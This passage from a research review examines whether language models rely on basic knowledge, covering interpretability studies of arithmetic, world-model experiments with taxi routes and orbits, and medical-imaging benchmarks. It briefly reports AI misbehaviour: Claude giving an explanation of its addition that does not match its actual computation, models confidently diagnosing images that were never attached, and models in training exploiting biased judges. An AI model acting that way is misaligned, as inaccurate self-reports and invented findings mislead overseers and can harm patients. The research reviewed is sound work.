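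For the median model, the benchmark's own wording gave the opposite of the model's usual result on 15.3% of TruthfulQA questions and 11.3% of MMLU questions. A study of prerequisites that asks a hard question and its prerequisite once each may therefore record a violation when the model would normally get both right.

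## How models reach right answers by other routes

Asking a model the same question many times shows how much its answers vary, but little about how it reaches them. To find that out, some researchers trace the computation inside a trained model. Others train a small model from scratch on data they control, so they know exactly what it had a chance to learn.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced the computations of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024. They built a stand-in for part of the model out of 30 million *features*, units that often respond to something a person can recognise, such as a number ending in 9. They followed which features activated which others on the way to an answer, then suppressed some features in the real model to check whether its answer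 changed as they had predicted from the tracing.

For 36 + 59, they found two paths running in parallel:

1. One path works with rough sizes. It combines "near 36" with "near 60" and produces "the sum is near 92".
2. The other path handles only the last digits. A feature that works like an entry in a memorised addition table takes "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" and produces "ends in 5".
3. The model combines the two results. The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

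The method taught in schools for 36 + 59 is to add 6 and 9 to get 15, write down the 5, carry the 1, and add 3 + 5 + 1 to get 9. Claude's method uses a rough sum instead of the carry to determine whether the answer is 85, 95 or 105. If the last step amounts to choosing the nearest number with the right final digit, the answer will be correct whenever the rough sum is off by less than 5. An estimate of 92 would lead to 95, but an estimate of 89 would lead to 85, which is 10 too low.

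When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it described carrying the 1. Lindsey and colleagues explain that a model learns to describe addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learns to add through a different process. This may also be part of why models can define a concept correctly and then misuse it, since the definition and the use can come from separate mechanisms.

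The feature for 6 + 9 was also active when Claude predicted the year in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998. Claude therefore used the same method of adding final digits to predict the date as it used for ordinary sums.

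The same technique can show whether a harder answer rests on a basic fact. Claude completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". When the researchers replaced the features for Texas with those for California, it answered "Sacramento". In a medical example, the prompt described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with abdominal pain, high blood pressure and raised liver enzymes. Claude suggested asking about visual disturbances, a warning sign of pre-eclampsia, which is a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt did not name. When the researchers suppressed the features for pre-eclampsia, Claude instead suggested asking about decreased appetite, which would fit a gallbladder problem.

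These experiments are the most direct evidence that some of a model's expert answers depend on the basic knowledge that justifies them. They can't show how common this is, because the technique gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts Lindsey and colleagues tried, and they published successful cases.

### Arithmetic by many small rules

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study of simpler models, found a less tidy method. It tested four open models, including two versions of Llama 3, on problems such as 226 − 68. In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons (roughly 1.5%) in each of the middle and later layers were enough to produce the right answers. Most of these neurons seemed to follow simple rules. For example, one was active when the result of a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and it made numbers in that range more likely.

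Several rules together can identify the answer, though none does so alone. Only the first rule below comes from the study, and the other two are invented.

| Candidate for 226 − 68 | Between 150 and 180 | Ends in 8 | Between 140 and 165 | Rules in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 148 | No | Yes | Yes | 2 |
| 157 | Yes | No | Yes | 2 |
| **158** | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| 168 | Yes | Yes | No | 2 |

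Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". They matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one rule, although they counted overlaps only a little above 60% as matches. To test whether the rules mattered, they switched off all the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy on the problems the rule applied to started at 95% and fell by an average of 29 percentage points. It fell less on other problems. Accuracy didn't fall to zero, partly because other rules still favoured the right answer.

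On average, the problems that the model got wrong had more neurons whose rules applied than the problems it got right, but those neurons gave the correct answer slightly less total support. Such a mistake is more like a close vote than a missing fact, which would help explain why a model can get one sum right and a similar one wrong, and why teaching it one more fact might not help.

Kantamneni and Tegmark describe a more orderly mechanism in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix, or spiral, and propose that the models add by combining rotations, much as moving a clock's hour hand five hours on from nine gives two. Nikankin and colleagues regard such repeating patterns as one part of a larger collection of rules. All of these models are old, and newer ones may add differently.

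### Directions without a coherent map

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model that gives good directions has learned the street map. They used a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections, along with the start and end points of real taxi rides. They wrote each route as a start, a destination and a series of compass directions, and trained models to predict the next direction without giving them the map.

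One model learned from shortest routes, a second from routes that were shortest after random changes to each street's length, and a third from random routes. The first model found the true shortest route for 97% of new pairs of start and destination.

A model with an accurate map should allow the same onward routes from an intersection, whichever route led there. On a test of this, where a perfect map would score 1, the model trained on shortest routes scored 0.10 and the one trained on random routes scored 0.50. The test is strict because it counts any direction the model gives more than a 1% probability, even if the model would almost never produce it.

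Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed a map from the third model's directions. It contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. As a control, they added mistakes to correct routes at the same rate as the model made them. The map reconstructed from those routes was much closer to the real one, so scattered mistakes alone don't explain the distortions.

They then forced the models off course by sometimes replacing the chosen direction with a random legal one. The table shows the share of trips on which each model still gave valid directions to the destination.

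| Training routes | No detours | 1% chance at each turn | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest, with altered street lengths | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

The shortest routes averaged about 41 tokens (120 million tokens divided by 2.9 million routes), so a 1% chance of a detour at each turn would lead to at least one detour on roughly a third of trips. Since about a third of trips failed, a single detour was probably enough to make the first model fail in most cases.

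An incoherent map doesn't always make a model fragile. Vafa and colleagues attribute this fragility to incoherent maps, but the model trained on random routes also had an incoherent map, and it coped well even when detours were possible at half of all turns. The kind of routes in the training data seems to matter at least as much as the map's coherence.

The third model also had more parameters and far more training data than the first. But these differences are unlikely to be the main explanation, because the second model handled detours worst even though it was as large as the third and had about ten times as many training routes as the first.

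The same mismatch appeared in ordinary language models on puzzles about where three people are sitting. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues allowed only one arrangement. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often gave different answers for each set about which further clues could be true, and scored 0.21 out of 1 for consistency.

### Orbits without a law of force

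Vafa, Chang and colleagues used planetary motion for a later experiment because physicists know the underlying law (*What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, 2025). They trained a 109-million-parameter model on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict each planet's next position. On new systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

Newton's law says that the force between a planet and its sun depends on their masses, *m*₁ and *m*₂, and on the distance *r* between them:

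*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

To see whether the model had learned anything like this, Vafa and colleagues trained it further to predict forces, giving it a small share of the correct values. They then used a program that searches for formulas to find the law that best described its predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's law. In one sample, the force varied with cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which does not depend on distance. When they trained a comparison model on the true masses, positions and velocities, the program recovered Newton's law every time.

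Predicting an orbit doesn't logically require knowing the force behind it, so this result is not a prerequisite violation. Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses long before Newton explained them. But the result shows that near-perfect predictions are weak evidence that a model has learned the law that produced the data.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced much of the failure to the way the model received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token. The model had to learn from the data which intervals were adjacent, and did so only roughly. Without accurate distances, it had little chance of finding a law that depends on distance.

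Liu and colleagues trained models on simpler orbits, entering positions as ordinary numbers with a little random noise. They measured how well a simple formula could recover different quantities from each model's internal activity, on a scale where 1 is perfect. For a model given the last 100 positions, the score was about 0.998 for the shape of the ellipse and about 0.9 for the force. For a model given only the last two, it was about 0.9 for the shape and about 0.999 for the force.

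The same kind of network can therefore end up closer to Kepler's description or to Newton's, depending on how much past data it receives. The model closer to Kepler's also predicted orbits more accurately, because noise affected it less. However, reading a quantity from a model's activity doesn't prove that the model uses it.

### Whether prerequisites help a model learn

A model that can learn advanced material by an unfamiliar route may not need the basics. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, tested this by continuing to train OLMo-2, an open model, on documents published after its original training data. They changed the model itself, whereas Cui and colleagues put solved prerequisite questions into the prompt.

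The researchers first confirmed that the model had gaps in its knowledge of the documents' prerequisites. The 7-billion-parameter version answered 68.6% of multiple-choice questions on those prerequisites correctly. After training on textbook chapters that another model had written to cover them, it answered 72.7% correctly.

They then compared three kinds of additional text for 12 computer science papers and 12 court opinions, keeping the total amount the same: prerequisite chapters, contextual material (the papers and rulings that the documents cite), and more repetition of the documents and their paraphrases. They measured how much the log probability of the correct answer rose, both for facts stated in the documents and for conclusions that required combining facts.

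| Additional text | Gain on conclusions | Gain on stated facts |
|---|---|---|
| Prerequisite chapters | 3.967 | 6.684 |
| Cited works | 3.881 | 6.866 |
| Repeated documents and paraphrases | 3.950 | 7.349 |

Prerequisite chapters helped more with conclusions than cited works did, but less with stated facts. One would expect this pattern if basic knowledge helps a model reason about new material, but the difference is small. Assuming natural logarithms, a gap of 0.086 makes the right answer about 9% more likely, whereas training on any of the kinds of text made it roughly 50 times more likely. The advantage of prerequisite chapters over repeating the documents is only about 2%, and repetition did better on the computer science papers.

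Lee and colleagues argue that the prerequisite chapters didn't help simply by containing the answers. Complete answers appeared slightly less often in the chapters than in the cited works. But their table shows that two-word fragments of the answers appeared more often in the chapters (0.154 per thousand tokens, compared with 0.095), although they write the opposite. They also give no margins of error for the gains.

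Placing the prerequisite chapters at the beginning, middle or end of training made no consistent difference to the results. A model may therefore benefit from having the basics anywhere in its training, whereas a pupil usually needs them first. The experiment modestly supports the view that basics matter to models. The tests on Texas and pre-eclampsia are stronger evidence, but they cover only a few answers.

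### Why the basics can be missing or unreliable

One explanation is that the training data contain *shortcuts*, patterns that lead to the right answer without the knowledge that justifies it. Vafa, Chen and colleagues give the extreme example of a version of Connect Four with seven columns, each 1,000 spaces deep, in which players keep dropping discs until the board is full. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

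Vafa, Chang and colleagues took models trained on the board game Othello and trained them further to reproduce the board. The models often got some squares wrong, but the wrong board frequently had exactly the same legal moves as the right one. The models had kept enough of the board to choose the next move, which was all their original training had required.

A second explanation is *uneven coverage* in the training data. The taxi models support it, since the random routes used to train one of them included many more of the situations that a detour creates. Similarly, an Othello model trained on artificial games played almost perfectly after being forced to change moves, while one trained on championship games failed immediately. Experts rarely make bad moves, so their games rarely show what to do after one. Professional writing may leave similar gaps, because experts seldom spell out what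 their readers already know, but these experiments don't test that.

Lee and colleagues' main experiment also suggests that variety matters. They explained the same documents in blog posts, textbook chapters and questions with answers. Under conditions close to the model's original training, adding these explanations raised accuracy on multiple-choice questions about conclusions from 41.7% with paraphrases alone to 49.2%.

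The third explanation is that developers often reward only the final answer. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this kind of training, describes letting a model try its own approach to a problem and then checking the answer. The method works well for mathematics and code because a program can check the answers. But a right answer earns the same reward whether the reasoning behind it was sound or flawed.

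Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that such training usually improves reasoning anyway. Let *p* be the share of attempts with sound reasoning, *α* the chance that sound reasoning gives the right answer, and *β* the chance that flawed reasoning does. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average reward is:

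*pα* + (1 − *p*)*β*

Training makes attempts that earn more than the average reward more likely and the others less likely. Suppose 40% of a model's attempts use sound reasoning, which gives the right answer 90% of the time, and the rest use flawed reasoning, which gives it 30% of the time. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer 0, the average reward is 0.54. Sound reasoning earns 0.9 on average, so it becomes more common. But if flawed reasoning gives the right answer 95% of the time and sound reasoning 99%, their average rewards are nearly equal, and training barely favors sound reasoning. If every attempt gives the right answer, the model learns nothing from the question.

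Their experiment fits this account. As they trained a 32-billion-parameter model on mathematics, the share of right answers with sound reasoning, as judged by a smaller model, rose steadily. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions (those it had solved at least once in 64 attempts before training) correctly almost every time, but a substantial share of its responses still contained flawed reasoning. If the same holds for elementary questions, rewarding right answers will do least to correct flawed reasoning on questions the model already answers correctly.

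Developers can reward individual steps instead, but this requires a way to judge them. *VeriGate* (2026) points out that the models usually used as judges can be biased, and that a model in training can learn to exploit their mistakes.

The three explanations are compatible, and a model may keep using a shortcut because the training data never penalise it. Controlled experiments, mostly on small or older models, support each explanation, but none traces a prerequisite violation in a current model to its cause.

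### When a different route matters

An unfamiliar method can be as good as a familiar one, or better. Claude's way of adding two-digit numbers is valid as long as its rough estimate is close enough, and people also use estimates to check sums. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the model that fitted ellipses predicted orbits better than the one that represented forces. Experienced doctors diagnose sepsis without working through the underlying biology. A model isn't necessarily at fault if it learns or uses the basics in a different order from people, and failing a prerequisite question doesn't by itself make its harder answer unsound.

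Researchers can sometimes verify a model's whole method. In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained a small model to add whole numbers with many digits. They checked its method completely, including the rare cases that training often neglects, such as 99,999 + 1, where the carry runs through every digit. Nobody can yet do this for the methods a large model uses in medicine or engineering.

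Without such a check, how a model reaches its answer matters most when conditions change. An ellipse fitted to a spacecraft's past positions will predict its path well until the engine fires. The ellipse can't account for the thrust, whereas someone who knows the law of force can add it and recalculate. Liu and colleagues suspect that models closer to Newton's description would perform better in unfamiliar situations, though they didn't test this.

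Ordinary test scores can hide the difference, because test questions usually resemble the training data. Two taxi models, one trained on shortest routes and the other on random routes, both gave valid directions on 99% of ordinary trips. With a 10% chance of a detour at each turn, the model trained on random routes still succeeded on every trip tested, while the one trained on shortest routes succeeded on only 8%.

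## Tests of basic checks in medicine

The taxi model trained on shortest routes worked well until something unusual happened on the way. In a hospital, the unusual event may be that software flips a scan, files it under the wrong body part or fails to attach it.

Clinicians check a scan before they interpret it, and they don't go on to a diagnosis if a check fails. Khan and colleagues list checks of the body part, view, side, orientation, type of image (such as X-ray, CT or MRI) and integrity of the images. A flipped chest film of an ordinary patient looks much like a film of someone with situs inversus, a rare condition in which the organs are a mirror image of the usual arrangement. Someone who skips the checks might diagnose the condition in a patient who doesn't have it. Integrity matters most when a study contains many images. If one slice of a brain scan is out of position, a comparison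 with an earlier scan may show a change that never happened.

A written exam can't test whether a model makes these checks on a real image, and current models do very well on written exams. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) gave 14 models 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The models scored between 67.5% and 94.7%, compared with a pass mark of 60% and an expert score of 87%.

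### Finding the image that doesn't belong

Khan and colleagues turned the checks into MedObvious, a set of 1,880 puzzles released in March 2026. Each puzzle shows a grid of four or nine medical images. The model has to find the one that doesn't belong, such as a flipped film or an abdominal image among chest images, or report that they all match. The images all match in 705 of the puzzles.

The best of the 17 models, a small open model called Qwen2.5-VL-7B, averaged 63.2%, compared with 88.4% for a human expert. Most models did worst on the normal grids, which had no odd image, and 15 of the 17 were right on less than half of them. GPT-5-nano was right on 73.1% of the grids with an odd image but only 14.8% of the normal ones. Qwen3-VL-8B was right on 2.9% of the normal grids, and the expert was right on 95.7%. Staff would soon learn to ignore a checker that raised so many false alarms.

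The form of the question also affected accuracy. MedGemma 1.5, a medical model, scored 86.1% when it stated the position of the odd image in its own words but 23.6% when it picked the answer from a list. The higher score shows that the model could usually tell the images apart, so an inability to do so doesn't explain the lower one.

The expert's scores may come from a small sample, since several of them (82.1%, 85.7% and 92.9%) match 23, 24 and 26 right answers out of 28. The puzzles also require comparing four scans, whereas a radiologist reading a single film can see that it is upside down without comparing it with three others.

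The six commercial models were all small or old: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 nano, GPT-5-nano and two Gemini Flash models. Their scores are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026, and later tests suggest that part of the problem is easier than the MedObvious results imply. In *Benchmarking VLM Medical Hallucination across 5 Modalities*, Cao and Peng (2026) asked 250 questions that did not fit the type of image supplied. GPT-4o noticed the mismatch 99.2% of the time and Qwen3-VL-8B 98.8%. A model that objected to every question would also do well on this test, but both models answered more than 60% of the ordinary questions correctly. Qwen3-VL-8B can evidently recognise types of image, so it probably scored 2.9% on normal grids because it is biased against answering that nothing is wrong.

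The same models did much worse when the question contained an explicit false claim about the patient. GPT-4o resisted the claim 34.4% of the time, and Qwen3-VL-8B, the best of the ten models tested, did so 38% of the time. A second image can also mislead a model. In *Trick-or-Treat* (2026), three frontier models received a clinical photograph and an X-ray that pointed to a different diagnosis. They sometimes described signs in the photograph that matched the X-ray but weren't there.

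### Expected anatomy and the actual image

In August 2025, Wolf, Hillenhagen and colleagues tested orientation more directly in *Your other Left!*. They took 4,878 slices from CT scans of the abdomen, flipped and rotated them at random, and asked four models questions such as whether the left kidney was below the stomach. They told the models to answer from the image, not from knowledge of anatomy. All four were right about half the time, no better than guessing.

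GPT-4o's answers to the left–right questions matched the image 50.6% of the time but matched standard human anatomy 75.7% of the time, so they were not random. The model seems to have based its answers largely on where organs usually are.

Some of this has an innocent explanation. Radiologists name sides from the patient's point of view, so "the liver is to the right of the stomach" remains true of an ordinary patient however the picture is turned. But GPT-4o's overall score was also near 50%, so it must have done poorly on the questions about above and below too, and the convention doesn't apply to those.

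In a further experiment, Wolf and colleagues put a letter on each of the two organs. GPT-4o was right about 60% of the time when the question gave both the names and the letters ("Is the left kidney (A) below the stomach (B)?"), and more than 85% of the time when it gave only the letters. The letters marked the organs in both versions, so difficulty in finding the kidney can't explain the difference. GPT-4o could compare positions, but the organ names seem to have prompted it to use its knowledge of anatomy instead of the image. Two of the other models, Llama 3.2 and Janus Pro, struggled even with markers on a blank background.

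Some patients' anatomy naturally differs from the textbook. In *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney*, Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues (2025) collected 100 images of unusual anatomy and 100 comparable images of typical anatomy, and asked 25 models simple questions such as how many fingers or kidneys were visible. Average accuracy was 71% on typical anatomy and 28% on unusual anatomy.

| | Typical anatomy | Unusual anatomy |
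|---|---|---|
| Three medical students | 91.2% | 83.0% |
| GPT-5 | 79.9% | 43.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.0% | 40.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.1% | 26.0% |

Most of the mistakes were answers that would fit normal anatomy. When a patient's kidneys had fused into one, the models counted two separate kidneys 96% of the time. Warning the models that the image might show a rare condition helped seven of the eight, but only by 4 to 14 percentage points. Changing how much the models reasoned changed their results on unusual anatomy by at most 4 points. Most models also chose an answer when they could have replied "unsure".

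These images are a better guide than flipped scans to how models would perform in medical work, because they show the actual anatomy of real patients and a surgeon needs to know how many kidneys a patient has. All the models in the table date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

### Diagnoses without an image

The most basic check is whether there is an image at all. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, March 2026) tested several leading models on 200 questions about pictures without supplying the pictures. One question was what type of fracture was visible in "this chest X-ray". The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described the missing picture more than 60% of the time on average. Adding instructions of the kind common in benchmarks raised the rate to 90–100% for most of them.

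Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without providing the images. Normal results and refusals were among the most common single responses, but disease diagnoses together outnumbered them. These diagnoses included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment.

A model can score well on a test of image reading without seeing the images. Across six benchmarks, four leading models kept an average of 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy when they had no images. That figure somewhat overstates the problem because it doesn't allow for guessing. One of the benchmarks consists of yes-or-no questions about radiology images. A model that scores 80% on it with the images would keep 62.5% of that score by guessing at random (50 / 80 = 0.625).

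They also trained a small text-only model on questions from ReXVQA, a large set of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays, with the images removed. On new questions from the set, it beat every leading model they tested and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. Guessing can't explain those scores, so the wording of the questions and options must give away many of the answers. The radiologists hadn't learned the patterns in that wording from hundreds of thousands of practice questions, so the comparison shows a weakness in the test, not that the model can do a radiologist's job.

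The researchers then removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image, which left about a quarter of the questions in each of three benchmarks. With the images, GPT-5.1's accuracy on questions about microscope images fell from 61.5% on the full set to 15.4% on the remaining questions. This is below the 20% expected from guessing among five options, which suggests that the remaining questions were mainly ones whose wording points to a wrong answer. The 15.4% is therefore too low an estimate of how well the model reads images.

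Later models differ widely in how often they diagnose from an image that isn't there. In *Hearsay*, Vohra (2026) sent three models 11,700 requests for a diagnosis, each falsely stating that an image was attached. Most requests also gave the patient's age, sex and race. GPT-5.4 invented diagnoses for every combination of patient and image type. Gemini 3.1 Pro almost never did, and its highest rate was about 6%. Claude Opus 4.7 usually refused, but when the request described a 65-year-old white man with a "skin mole", it diagnosed melanoma in 94 of 100 replies. When Vohra changed "mole" to "lesion", the model refused all 100 times.

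In 62 of the 94 replies, Claude acknowledged in its explanation that the image was missing but still entered a diagnosis in the diagnosis field. Yang and Wang found the same inconsistency in their engineering problems. Software that copied only the diagnosis into a patient's record would omit the warning. Vohra asked for a completed form, which may have encouraged the mistake, and the format also prevented Claude from reasoning before it answered.

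Why would a model describe a picture that doesn't exist? Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace the behaviour to training. Let *Q* be the question, *V* the image and *A* the answer. Training minimises a loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the right answers. The best model that ignores the image has a loss only slightly higher than the best model that uses it if the question already gives most of the answer away:

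loss without image − loss with image = *I*(*A*; *V* | *Q*)

The term on the right is the information the image adds about the answer once the question is known. When it is small, training does little to favour a model that uses the image. Ordinary training data also contain no questions with missing or mismatched images, so the model never learns to decline to answer them.

Ahmed and colleagues added such examples, with a refusal as the correct answer, and retrained ten open models. The models gave unfounded answers on 45% to 88% of blank or wrong images before retraining, and on 3% to 18% afterwards. However, the retrained models sometimes refused valid images. Four training runs of the same model produced refusal rates from 3.5% to 25% on valid images. Blank images no longer caused unfounded answers, and most of the remaining errors involved a wrong image of the right kind, such as another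 patient's chest film. Hospital staff may also find this mix-up the hardest to notice.

### Exam questions without their options

The wording of written exam questions might give away the answers, as it can with image questions. In November 2026 Nananukul and Kejriwal tested this by giving 12 models 2,576 exam questions twice, once with the answer options and once without. Without the options, average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Every model lost about 24 to 40 percentage points, and the two that lost the most were MedGemma models, which Google had trained specially for medicine.

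Blind guessing accounts for only a small part of the drop. A model that could answer 76.4% of the questions without guessing and picked at random from four options on the rest would score 82.3% (0.764 + 0.236 / 4 ≈ 0.823), so guessing would add about 6 of the 31 points. The options also help a model rule out wrong answers or recall something it would not have produced without them. Calderon and colleagues found a similar gap between facts that models had stored and facts they could recall.

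Some of the drop comes from the questions. One asks for "the true statement" about a milk tooth, which has no single answer without the options. A separate model, Claude Sonnet 5, marked the written answers against the official key, so a sensible answer that differed from the key could count as wrong. A veterinarian who reviewed 50 of the model's verdicts agreed with 49. This shows that the marking followed the key, but not that the key listed every acceptable answer. Nobody gave doctors the questions without options, but they would probably lose marks too.

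These public questions might also have been in the models' training data. To look for signs of this, Nananukul and Kejriwal showed each model only the answer options and asked it to write the question. The two strongest models, Qwen 3.7 Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna, each produced a matching question about a quarter of the time, and the weakest did so 9.3% of the time.

Four related drug names can suggest what a question was about, so a match doesn't prove that the model remembered it. The accepted reconstructions contained on average only 18.5% of the original question's words, with rarer words counting for more, so they were far from word-for-word. Average accuracy was 88.4% on questions that the models could reconstruct and 81.0% on the others. Without answer options, the gap was wider (62.9% against 48.4%). Easier questions may also be easier to reconstruct, which would explain some of this difference.

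Having answer options to choose from therefore explains a good deal of the exam scores, and memorised questions don't seem to explain most of them. A licensing score above 90% shows that a model can usually recognise the right answer among four, but it is weaker evidence that the model would think of the answer from a patient's description of symptoms, without a list.

### Hard cases from practice

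*ClinEdge* (Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan, 2026) combines images, patient histories and treatment decisions in 32 real cases, mostly orthopaedic. Each case contains something likely to mislead a hasty reader, such as a second fracture or a history that contradicts the X-ray. Results reported in October 2026 cover seven products, tested through their public interfaces. An orthopaedic surgeon graded the answers against what had happened to the patient, and 19 other doctors reviewed the grades.

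The two best products, Microsoft Copilot and Sarvam 105B, passed 8 of the 32 cases. Claude Fable 5 passed 7 and ChatGPT 5.6 Sol passed 5. These differences are too small to rank the products, but all of them did badly. Every product failed the same 11 cases. When a product failed a case, it never expressed uncertainty or asked for a better image.

On 9 of the 11 multiple-choice cases, most of the products chose the same wrong option, so a hospital that used a second product to check the first would often have received the same wrong answer from both.

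This agreement may be weaker outside this test, because several of the wrong options were mistakes that AI systems had already made when answering freely. Sharma and colleagues also report that pairs of products agreed on 74.4% of pass-or-fail results, compared with 66.8% if their failures had been independent. The 66.8% figure assumes that all the cases are equally hard (0.21² + 0.79² ≈ 0.668, where 0.21 is the overall pass rate). If some cases are harder for every product, agreement will exceed that figure even when the products fail for different reasons.

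One case comes close to a prerequisite violation. It paired an image with a misleading history. All seven products chose the right option, but three had misread the image, so the graders failed them. Grading only the chosen option would have given all seven full marks.

Six of the patients appeared twice, once with options and once without, and the two results differed in 16 of the 42 pairs. Sharma and colleagues attribute these differences to the format, but some could be ordinary variation between attempts, because each product answered each version only once and some products gave different answers to the same case on different days.

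### Misreading and misjudging

A wrong treatment plan can come from misreading the image or from drawing the wrong conclusion from a correct reading. Sharma and colleagues found both kinds of error. One X-ray showed fractures of the thigh bone and the kneecap, but only two of the seven products identified both fractures. A product can't plan treatment for a fracture it has missed, even if its reasoning is otherwise sound.

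In another case, the patient's symptoms sounded alarming, but the written history contained a harmless explanation. Six of the seven products still recommended tests for serious disease. The case had no image to misread, so this was a failure of judgment. In the graders' notes, however, a wrong plan usually followed from an earlier misreading or omission.

These skills are easier to separate with tasks that each require only one of them. In an October 2026 study of fast models, Yang and colleagues sorted 78 medical tasks by where the answer has to come from. The table gives the average score of the best model for each task, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.

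| What the model has to do | Score |
|---|---|
| Recall medical knowledge | 0.94 |
| Find information stated in a text | 0.93 |
| Judge a case described in a text | 0.83 |
| Recognise the type, body part or quality of an image | 0.89 |
| Detect a finding in a single image | 0.84 |
| Detect a finding in a full CT or MRI scan | 0.69 |

The models did fairly well on the fourth row, which covers several checks that clinicians make first, but they did worse at finding disease, especially in full scans. The test procedure may explain part of that weakness. The models saw slices taken at fixed intervals, one at a time, so a small clot could lie between two slices or be hard to recognise in a single one.

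The models were also weak at judgment. Triage nurses, who decide how urgently each emergency patient needs care, chose the right level 85% of the time, while the best model did so 56% of the time from written information. These models answer without reasoning first. Generative models from the same families were 3 to 5 percentage points more accurate across a sample of tasks, a small improvement compared with the 29-point gap between the best model and the nurses.

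In two other benchmarks, models misread the details of an abnormality. *RadSight* (2026) reports that medical models often get the location, size and density of a lesion wrong. *CheXpercept* (2026) divides the reading of a chest X-ray into stages and finds that models do poorly on a later stage even when the test corrects their earlier mistakes. Medical models did consistently worse on it than general ones, perhaps because their extra training taught them more about medical text than about images. The weakness also appears outside scans, in *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026), which tests consumer chat products on the direction of letters on eye charts.

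If a model misreads images but reasons well, a hospital can have a radiologist supply the findings in writing. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the best model was almost perfect at picking out findings already stated in chest X-ray reports. Written findings won't help if the model's reasoning is at fault, as when it recommends surgery for a patient who needs rest.

### From wrong answers to harm

None of these tests followed patients whose care depended on a model's answer. An error found in testing would harm a patient only if the same situation arose in practice, the model got it wrong there too, nobody caught the mistake and it changed the patient's treatment.

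Suppose one scan in 1,000 fails to reach the model, the model invents a report for 60% of those, and staff overlook one invented report in ten. About six scans in 100,000 would then lead to an unnoticed false report (0.001 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.00006). Only the 60% comes from a test, and for Gemini 3.1 Pro it would be at most about 6%. The other two numbers are assumptions, and the real rates depend on the hospital's software and staff as much as on the model.

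The frequency of unusual anatomy is better known. Mayer and colleagues cite rates of about one person in 500 for a horseshoe kidney, in which the two kidneys are fused, and one in 10,000 for situs inversus. They also tested whether miscounting kidneys would lead to bad decisions, using a small set of treatment questions whose answers depended on the anatomy. The three models tested did better on the unusual patients than on the typical ones, the opposite of the earlier result. They tended to choose the more cautious option, which was right for unusual anatomy and wrong for typical anatomy. Overall, they did about as well as a rule that ignored the image. If models behaved this way in practice, much of the harm might be unnecessary tests and delays for patients with typical anatomy.

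ClinEdge is closer to medical practice, because its graders asked whether each answer would be acceptable care if someone acted on it as given. But its cases were chosen to be difficult, so its 21% pass rate can't be applied to routine patients. No doctors attempted the same cases, and doctors also misread scans and sometimes operate on the wrong side of the body. To measure harm, researchers would have to compare similar patients treated with and without a model's help, and count the errors the model prevented as well as those it caused.

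## Basic errors in products people use

Patients and hospital staff usually use a model through a product, which adds instructions and tools, sets how long the model reasons, and may shrink uploaded pictures. The developer can change any of these without telling users. Most benchmarks bypass the product and send questions through an application programming interface (API), the connection that programmers use. A model can therefore pass a test of basic skills through the API and fail it in the app, or the other way round.

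### Which way the letter E points

*Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts*, a July 2026 study from the University of Calgary, tested the products themselves on a basic skill taken from an eye test for people who can't read the Latin alphabet, such as young children. Every symbol on the chart is a capital E turned to point up, down, left or right, and the patient says which way it points.

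The researchers uploaded seven charts to the consumer chat products of Claude, GPT, Grok and Gemini. On four charts, one for each direction, all 61 letters pointed the same way. Two charts mixed the directions, and one was an ordinary letter chart, included to test whether a product would detect that the task didn't apply. Up to three people ran each product in its fast mode and its slower "thinking" mode, with and without a written rule for working out the direction. The tests produced 920 usable trials and 50,420 judgments of individual letters.

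| | Overall accuracy, fast | Overall accuracy, thinking | Chart pointing up, fast | Chart pointing up, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 97.0% | 93.3% | 96.6% | 97.5% |
| Claude | 76.3% | 78.9% | 0.0% | 35.1% |
| Grok | 64.1% | 96.6% | 64.3% | 100% |
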